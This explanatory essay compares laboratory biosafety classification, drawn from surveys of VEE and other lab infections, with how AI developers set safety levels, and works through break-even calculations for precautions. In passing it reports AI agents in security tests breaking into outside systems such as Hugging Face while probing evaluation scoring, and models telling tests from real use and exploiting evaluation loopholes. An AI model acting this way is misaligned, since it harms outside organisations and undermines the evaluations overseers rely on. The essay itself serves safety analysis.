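Too few laboratories worked with VEE virus in type A conditions for the survey to show how dangerous those conditions were. In the table, the rate for type A laboratories, which had no containment, is about a quarter of the rate for type B laboratories, which had trained staff and restricted access. But the type A rate rests on one illness, at a Mexican laboratory where only one person was at risk, and its range includes the type B rate.

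The result for type D is more informative. At the type C rate, the type D laboratories would have had about 11 illnesses, but they had none. So large a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the safety cabinets may not account for all of it.

Vaccination probably explains part of the difference. Almost all the people who fell ill in type B laboratories were unvaccinated, even though the survey's definition of type B called for vaccinating staff. Some of these laboratories' records go back to 1949, while the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, the type D institute named in the list, reported on the years 1971 to 1976, when an effective vaccine existed. Vaccination did not always prevent infection, since all three people infected at a laboratory in Panama had been vaccinated within the previous year and a half.

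The intensity of the work is also hard to compare. The experience number understates very heavy use, so laboratories that handled VEE virus constantly would seem to have a higher infection rate than they did. If the busiest laboratories were mostly type B, this would make type B look worse. The type C rate may also be too high, because four of the six type C illnesses came from laboratories that reported cases without saying how many people were at risk. If the survey left those laboratories' work out of the experience total, the type C rate for the remaining laboratories would be about 0.2 per 100 units instead of 0.6.

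Testing at the Army laboratory found antibodies in two people who had not been ill. A laboratory that did not test its staff would have reported no silent infections, and could also have missed mild cases that looked like influenza.

The ranges in the table also assume that infections are independent, but they tend to cluster. Of the 118 VEE cases known by 1967, 24 came from a single episode. One such accident would have changed the rate for any of the four types.

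Results for other viruses show no clearer pattern. For lymphocytic choriomeningitis virus, which mice carry, type A laboratories had the highest rate, at 7 illnesses in 285 units (2.5 per 100), and type B had 2 in 509 (0.4 per 100). But all seven type A illnesses occurred at one NIH laboratory, where ten people were at risk. Good equipment did not always prevent infections. At a Buenos Aires laboratory that reported itself as type D, with a question mark, 10 of 37 people fell ill with Junín virus.

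SALS could use the survey without precise rates. It put chikungunya virus in group 3B because laboratories had reported significant numbers of infections through the air, and the survey also helped to move West Nile virus into that group. All of those infections resulted from handling the viruses too loosely, and the committee learned how dangerous the viruses were only after people had caught them.

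Researchers still use records of past laboratory infections. *Comparison of Aerosol- and Percutaneous-acquired Venezuelan Equine Encephalitis* (Rusnak, Dupuy and colleagues, 2018) examines cases among laboratory workers and support staff to help judge vaccines against airborne VEE virus. Exposing volunteers to the virus to test a vaccine would be unethical, so researchers rely on animal experiments and use the human cases to see how well the animals represent people.

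### AI models that reached real systems during tests

Nobody appears to have compiled comparable figures for AI models. Two incidents that came to light in July 2026 show how a developer's precautions can fail, although neither is a simple case of under-classification. Setting up a test badly is a different mistake from misjudging a model's abilities.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured security evaluations, some of them as early as April. A correctly classified model can do this if testers leave open a connection they meant to close, just as a virus correctly assigned to BSL-3 can escape if staff leave the laboratory door open. By Anthropic's account, the environment was at fault, so the incident does not count as under-classification.

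OpenAI's case is harder to classify. Agents that it was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from outside systems. METR investigated independently and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation scored them.

OpenAI had treated its leading models as High in cybersecurity since February, but the High safeguards were meant mainly for customers, and during testing it relied on isolation. If the isolation was simply faulty, this was another badly configured test. If OpenAI had underestimated its agents' ability to get out, it had set their level too low for testing.

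OpenAI later restricted and monitored Astra even during training and testing, which suggests that misjudgment played some part in the incident. If OpenAI had blamed only one badly configured test, it would have had less reason to tighten its controls so broadly. The incident is therefore best counted as a partial case of under-classification, and it harmed an outside company before any customer was involved.

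### How soon the mistake shows

The time it takes for laboratory infections to show that an agent was classified too low varies widely. Marburg virus made people ill within a week. The first New York laboratory worker developed brucellosis after about five weeks, and doctors in that investigation diagnosed some cases only years after the first positive blood culture. Melioidosis usually appears within three weeks but can stay hidden for months or years. Laboratories had worked with Semliki Forest virus for years without a recorded illness before the first one, which was fatal.

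When a model attacks a computer system, the victim may notice quickly. Hugging Face announced the attack within days, but Anthropic disclosed its earliest incidents about three months after they happened. If nobody had checked the records of those tests, the victims might never have learned which model was responsible.

Misuse by customers is harder to detect. If someone used a model to plan a biological attack, no one at the developer would fall ill, and the first evidence might be the attack itself. Even then, investigators might not discover that a model had helped. A developer can search its users' conversations, but it can miss some, as Anthropic missed its contractors' conversations for 11 months.

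Setting the level too high usually takes even longer to notice, because nobody falls ill when a laboratory keeps a harmless virus at BSL-3. But the agent or model stays under someone's control, so the mistake can still be corrected years later. When the level is too low, how well the mistake can be corrected depends on how far the harm has spread by the time anyone notices.

### Whether the mistake can be undone

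Laboratories can often limit the damage after they discover that the level was too low. They can offer exposed staff antibiotics for *Brucella*, test their blood for months and move the culture to a biosafety cabinet. The 1967 Marburg outbreak stopped after six secondary cases. These measures come too late for anyone who has died, but every laboratory that holds a sample can still adopt the higher level, as laboratories did when SALS moved Semliki Forest virus to BSL-3.

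If a developer sets the level too low for a model it runs on its own computers, it can switch on classifiers for every user at once, send risky requests to a weaker model or withdraw the model. Anthropic could have done any of these with Claude Sonnet 4 if later evidence had shown that ASL-2 was not enough. But a developer cannot take back answers the model has already given, so someone who learned from it how to overcome a difficult step in making a weapon would still know how.

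Once someone has stolen a model's weights, the developer can't use its classifiers and monitoring to prevent misuse of the stolen copy. The model's own refusals are weak protection, because further training can remove them. Anthropic and OpenAI make versions of their own models that do not refuse dangerous requests for testing, and someone with the weights and enough computing power could try to do the same.

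A developer that deliberately publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, but it has chosen to take that risk and can test the model thoroughly first. Those tests can only cover what people can do with the model at the time. A provisional classification is supposed to be open to revision in both directions, but if new tools or training methods make a published model more dangerous than its tests suggested, raising its level would not affect the copies other people hold.

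Two things reduce the harm from publishing a dangerous model. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, which keeps some potential attackers from using it. A published model also adds less danger if equally capable ones are already available, and newer models soon overtake it. However, a model that could help a novice when it was published can give the same help ten years later. The danger from its cyber skills may shrink as software companies patch the flaws it finds, but people cannot become resistant to a new virus as quickly.

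The closest equivalent in biology to a model's published weights is a virus's genetic sequence. A laboratory can destroy its vials or move them to a stricter room, but it cannot withdraw a sequence it has published. Skilled researchers can rebuild some viruses from the sequence alone, though few people have the laboratory skill this takes, as the novices' low success rates in Hong and colleagues' trial suggest. Using a model's published weights takes much less skill, because the copy already works.

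## How to choose a level when the hazard is uncertain

A laboratory director or an AI developer can compare the two kinds of mistake by making three estimates. Let *p* be the chance that the virus or model belongs in the higher class, *H* the expected harm that the higher level would prevent in that case, and *C* the burden of the higher level, which someone bears whether or not the danger is real.

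### The break-even chance

Staying at the lower level costs p × H on average, and moving up costs C. The higher level is therefore the better choice when

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

The higher level is worth applying when the chance that it is needed exceeds the *break-even chance*, C ÷ H, where C is the cost of the higher level and H is the harm it would prevent. If the cost is a twentieth of the harm, the break-even chance is 5 per cent.

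H is only the harm that the higher level would prevent. If a safety cabinet stops three quarters of infections, H is three quarters of the harm that infections would do without it. C includes money, delayed research and wrongly refused requests. H and C have to be in the same unit.

Doctors reason the same way when deciding whether to treat a patient without a firm diagnosis. Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, give the threshold for treatment as l ÷ (l + b), where l is the loss from treating a healthy person and b is the net benefit of treating a sick one. For safety levels, l is C and b is H − C, so the threshold is again C ÷ H.

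### Two examples with invented numbers

All the figures in these examples are invented. Suppose a laboratory plans 20 weeks of work on an unidentified virus and has to choose between BSL-2 and BSL-3. BSL-3 would add $40,000 in space, staff time and delay. If the virus does need BSL-3, working at BSL-2 would add a 10 per cent chance of an infection, and an infection would cost $8 million on average, allowing for the chance that the worker dies or infects others. The expected harm from wrongly choosing BSL-2, H, is therefore $800,000, and BSL-3 is worth the extra $40,000 if the chance that the virus needs it, p, is above 5 per cent. The staff put p at 10 per cent, so they should choose BSL-3.

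Suppose an AI developer is considering a year of stricter safeguards for a new model, at a cost of $100 million including lost business and the burden on users whose legitimate requests the model refuses. The developer can estimate H using the method in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which multiplies the number of attacks a year by the chance that an attack succeeds and the harm from a successful attack. Suppose two groups a year attempt a biological attack, a dangerous model would raise each group's chance of success by half a percentage point, and a successful attack would kill 20,000 people. A dangerous model would then cause 200 deaths a year on average. At $10 million a death that is $2 billion, and if the safeguards prevent half of it, H is $1 billion. The break-even chance is $100 million divided by $1 billion, or 10 per cent. The developer puts p at 20 per cent, so it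 should apply the safeguards.

Changing H tenfold in either direction gives these results:

| Example | H | Break-even chance | Estimated p | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | $80,000 | 50% | 10% | BSL-2 |
| Virus | $800,000 | 5% | 10% | BSL-3 |
| Virus | $8 million | 0.5% | 10% | BSL-3 |
| AI model | $100 million | 100% | 20% | Ordinary safeguards |
| AI model | $1 billion | 10% | 20% | Stricter safeguards |
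| AI model | $10 billion | 1% | 20% | Stricter safeguards |

With the lowest value of H for the AI model, the safeguards would barely be worth using even if the developer were certain the model was dangerous.

A tenfold error in H is easy to make, particularly for AI. A laboratory can consult records of past infections, such as the SALS survey. An AI developer calculates H by multiplying several guesses, so if two of them are each three times too high, H is nine times too high.

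*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* also divides an attack into stages, beginning with the choice of an agent, and multiplies the chances of getting through each one. A model that doubles the chance at the planning stage therefore doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If the later stages are so hard that only one attempt in 100,000 would succeed without the model, doubling that chance adds very little risk. This is the main reason Peppin and colleagues argue that help with planning matters less than it seems. But if a model doubles the chance at three stages, the overall chance rises eightfold.

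A decision-maker who is unsure of H should use its average, which depends mostly on the highest values. If the three values for the AI model are equally likely, the average is $3.7 billion and the break-even chance is 2.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the middle value. Uncertainty about H is therefore a reason for more caution, as long as the large values are as believable as the small ones. Otherwise, anyone could justify any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster.

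People's instincts about when to take a precaution can differ widely from the calculated threshold. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies of tuberculosis, for which laboratory cultures often give results too late to guide treatment. The calculations favoured treating patients whose chance of having the disease was above around 2 to 3 per cent, but most doctors said they would not treat below 20 to 50 per cent. One explanation is that doctors regard a death from unnecessary treatment as worse than a death from untreated disease. Someone choosing a safety level may likewise give more weight to a project they delayed or a user they blocked than to harm from too little protection.

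### When a test is worth doing

A test helps only if its result could change the decision. Its *sensitivity* is the share of dangerous items it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless items it clears.

Suppose the AI developer has a test with a sensitivity of 60 per cent and a specificity of 80 per cent. Of 1,000 models like this one, 200 would be dangerous and 800 harmless. The test would clear 80 of the dangerous ones and 640 of the harmless ones, so a cleared model would still have an 11 per cent chance of being dangerous. That is above the break-even chance of 10 per cent, so the developer should apply the stricter safeguards whatever the result, and the test is not worth paying for. If the test's sensitivity were 90 per cent, the chance after a clear result would fall to 3 per cent, and the developer could use ordinary safeguards for a cleared model.

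Tests are less sensitive to dangerous abilities when models behave differently during them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. A reassuring result may therefore no longer justify the lower safety level.

Pauker and Kassirer showed in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) that an imperfect test creates two thresholds. Below the testing threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the test-treatment threshold, the doctor should treat without testing. In the terms used here, with Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and t for the cost of the test, the formulas that Böttcher and Felder give become:

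testing threshold = [(1 − Sp) × C + t] ÷ [(1 − Sp) × C + Se × (H − C)]

test-treatment threshold = [Sp × C − t] ÷ [Sp × C + (1 − Se) × (H − C)]

For the virus, a $5,000 test with 95 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity is worth doing if p is between about 1.2 and 42 per cent. If p is 10 per cent, the laboratory should test.

A developer that runs several tests also has to decide how to combine the results. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity after it passed all three warning tests. Suppose each of three tests flags 90 per cent of dangerous models and clears 80 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. A rule that requires all three flags catches 73 per cent of dangerous models and clears 99 per cent of harmless ones. A rule that requires just one flag catches 99.9 per cent of dangerous models but clears 51 per cent of harmless ones.

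With the AI numbers above, mistakes would cost $49 million on average under the all-three rule and $39 million under the any-flag rule. If H were ten times larger, they would cost $537 million and $41 million. OpenAI required all three because it had concluded that a severe attack takes all three skills. But a model with all three skills can still fail one test by chance, and this matters more as the stakes rise.

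### When a slow test is worth waiting for

These thresholds assume that the test result arrives at once. If the test takes weeks, the laboratory must also choose a safety level to use while it waits. Suppose that the test is perfectly accurate, and that $20,000 of the $40,000 for BSL-3 is a non-recoverable set-up cost and the rest is spent at $1,000 a week. If the virus is dangerous, BSL-3 prevents $40,000 of harm a week, or $4,000 a week on average when p is 10 per cent.

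If the laboratory tests first and works at BSL-2 meanwhile, it accepts $4,000 a week in expected harm. If it starts at BSL-3, it pays $1,000 a week and risks wasting the set-up cost. The virus will turn out to be harmless nine times in ten, so the average waste is $18,000. The two plans cost the same when

4,000 × T = 18,000 + 1,000 × T

where T is the length of the test in weeks. This gives six weeks. A shorter test is worth waiting for at BSL-2, and with a longer one the laboratory should start at BSL-3. In general,

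longest wait = (1 − p) × set-up cost ÷ (p × weekly harm prevented − weekly cost)

If H is ten times larger, the longest wait falls to about three days. If H is ten times smaller, the expected harm is $400 a week, less than BSL-3 costs to run, so testing first is better however long the test takes.

The laboratory could instead leave the vial in the freezer and test a sample after killing the virus in it. If each week of delay costs $5,000, waiting is better than starting at BSL-3 if the test takes less than about four and a half weeks.

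Slow tests are a bigger problem for AI developers because stronger models may be on sale before the result arrives, as with the trial by Hong and colleagues. A late result can still improve the estimate of H for later models, but it cannot save much of the cost of safeguards for the tested model.

### Precautions that are easy to reverse or split

If the higher level has no set-up cost, the laboratory has no reason to wait for test results before adopting it. It should start at BSL-3 whenever the expected harm in a week exceeds the weekly cost, and test afterwards. In this example, the break-even chance falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent because only the weekly cost counts. This supports Anthropic's decision to build its classifiers early, since the company could then apply them to later models without paying most of the set-up cost again.

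This argument assumes that someone reverses the precaution. Claude Opus 4 apparently kept its ASL-3 protections until Anthropic retired it. A developer that plans for a few weeks of extra cost but never finishes the tests incurs all of C. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early and leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data.

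By contrast, a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so H includes the harm in every year that someone might use the copies. If that harm were $1 billion a year for ten years, H would be $10 billion, and a 1 per cent chance of danger would justify spending $100 million on holding the weights back for further tests.

Adopting part of the higher level can be better than adopting all of it. Suppose that working in safety cabinets with respirators would cost the laboratory $4,000 and prevent 70 per cent of the harm, or $560,000. The rest of BSL-3, including the filtered exhaust, would cost $36,000 and prevent the other $240,000. The cabinets and respirators are worth adding if p is above 0.7 per cent, and the rest if p is above 15 per cent. At a p of 10 per cent, the laboratory should add only the cabinets and respirators, although the full package would still be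 better than nothing.

The calculation works only if the safeguards are independent. Classifiers do not prevent misuse of a stolen model, so a developer that assessed their cost separately from the cost of security could decide to skip the security and lose most of the classifiers' benefit.

### Whether precaution can be demanded on both sides

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that regulators should act against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved it. The main objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the principle is incoherent because every option carries risks, including the precautions themselves. For example, keeping every unidentified virus at BSL-4 would protect laboratory staff but might delay a vaccine. A rule against any step that might cause serious harm would therefore forbid both requiring BSL-4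 and not requiring it.

The objection applies to strong versions of the principle. Sunstein (2008), in *Precautions & nature*, accepts the weak version, that a lack of decisive evidence is no reason to refuse protection. In his view, strong versions seem to give guidance only because people overlook part of the problem. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, lists several reasons why they do. People feel losses more than missed gains, so they give more weight to a sick technician than to a drug that nobody invented. They also focus on a terrible outcome and ignore how unlikely it is, which leaves p out of the formula, and they overlook the wider effects of the precaution, which undercounts C.

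In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel defends the principle against the objection, which he calls a dilemma, that its weak version is trivial and its strong version contradicts itself. He rejects the common reply that the principle should apply only when the evidence of harm passes some minimum, because the evidence that the precaution is harmful may pass it too. He argues instead that a precaution must be proportionate, which he defines by two tests. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution does not also recommend against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution among those that pass the consistency test.

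Suppose a developer's rule is to take precautions against any action for which there is some scientific evidence that it could cause mass deaths. If a model did well on tests related to biological weapons, the rule supports adding classifiers to it. The same rule gives no reason to reject the classifiers, because nobody has comparable evidence that refusing one query in 2,000 could kill thousands of people. A permanent ban on growing unknown viruses might fail this consistency test, since it could leave doctors without a vaccine in the next epidemic. Efficiency leads to the same result as in the split BSL-3 example, where the cabinets and respirators were worth adding and the other measures were not.

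Steel also holds that decision-makers should avoid rules that can leave them unable to act when the science is uncertain. The formula could become such a rule if a developer refused to act until it had exact values for p and H. Rough values are often enough, since the preferred choice in both examples changed only at the lowest H.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* criticizes Steel's version for leaving terms such as "catastrophic" vague. It also objects that he counts the same harm two or three times, because he builds caution into the science, the choice of decision rule and the rule itself. AI developers could also double-count. OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers on its biology tests, which raises the score, and may then treat a model as High because it cannot rule the level out. Each step is defensible, but a developer that also used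 a pessimistic H would count the same doubt three times. It is better to estimate p and H as accurately as possible and apply caution only when comparing them with C.

Nobody can list everything an unknown virus or a new model might do. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) adds a category for undescribed outcomes to the list of known ones. The higher safety level is better if its advantage in that category, multiplied by the weight the category deserves, exceeds what it gives up in the listed outcomes. This justifies extra caution when most surprises are likely to be harmful, as they may be with an unidentified virus. But the weight can't be measured, so two careful people could reach opposite decisions.

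### Who pays for each mistake

So far, C and H have covered everyone's losses, but the people who choose the level usually bear only some of them. If they bear the same share of C as of H, the shares cancel out and the break-even chance is unchanged. Laboratory staff come fairly close to this, because they do the slow work at BSL-3 or in BSL-4 suits and are usually the first to fall ill if the level is too low. The balance is worse when a virus spreads easily, because families and neighbours then bear more of the harm, or when a director who never opens the vials makes the decision.

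A developer bears most of C, in computing, staff and lost customers, although blocked users bear some of it. Outsiders would suffer most of H. Suppose the developer in the earlier example bears 80 per cent of C, or $80 million, and would lose only 10 per cent of H, or $100 million, through lawsuits and lost business. Its own break-even chance is 80 per cent, compared with 10 per cent when everyone's losses count. A developer that considered only its own interests would therefore use ordinary safeguards for a model with a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous.

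This pushes a developer towards setting the level too low, and competition adds to the pressure. A contributor to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, predicted that firms would release models even when they understood that serious harm was likely. The pressure can also affect the estimate of p. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that organisations with a commercial interest in release design their tests to confirm that a product is ready rather than to find as many failures as possible. Employees can do this without dishonesty, by accepting reassuring results quickly and rechecking worrying ones.

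Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless raised their safeguards without proof of danger, so other motives must matter. One is fear of a public backlash after a disaster, which would increase the developer's share of H. Cheaper safeguards also give the developer more reason to act. If C in the example fell from $100 million to $10 million, the developer's own break-even chance would fall from 80 to 8 per cent.

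It also helps to set the acceptable risk before anyone sees the test results. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) note that American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. They recommend using similar limits to help set capability thresholds for AI, partly because a limit chosen in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting more risk. But they think AI risk estimates are too unreliable to decide a release on their own. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the choice of decision method for such cases as an unsolved problem.

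A fixed limit also gives a company a reason to produce low risk estimates, as Koessler and colleagues acknowledge, so someone without a stake in the release would have to make or check them. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set the limits. But regulators can be biased toward caution, because the public is likely to blame them for a disaster and unlikely to notice a medicine that arrives late.

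Insurance would make developers pay for more of the harm in advance. A contributor to the expert survey suggested that developers could form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, which would set minimum standards and enforce them. Each member would then have a financial interest in the others' safety levels. But the mutual could not pay for a pandemic, so premiums would reflect only part of H. A developer that considered only its own costs would still set its level too low.
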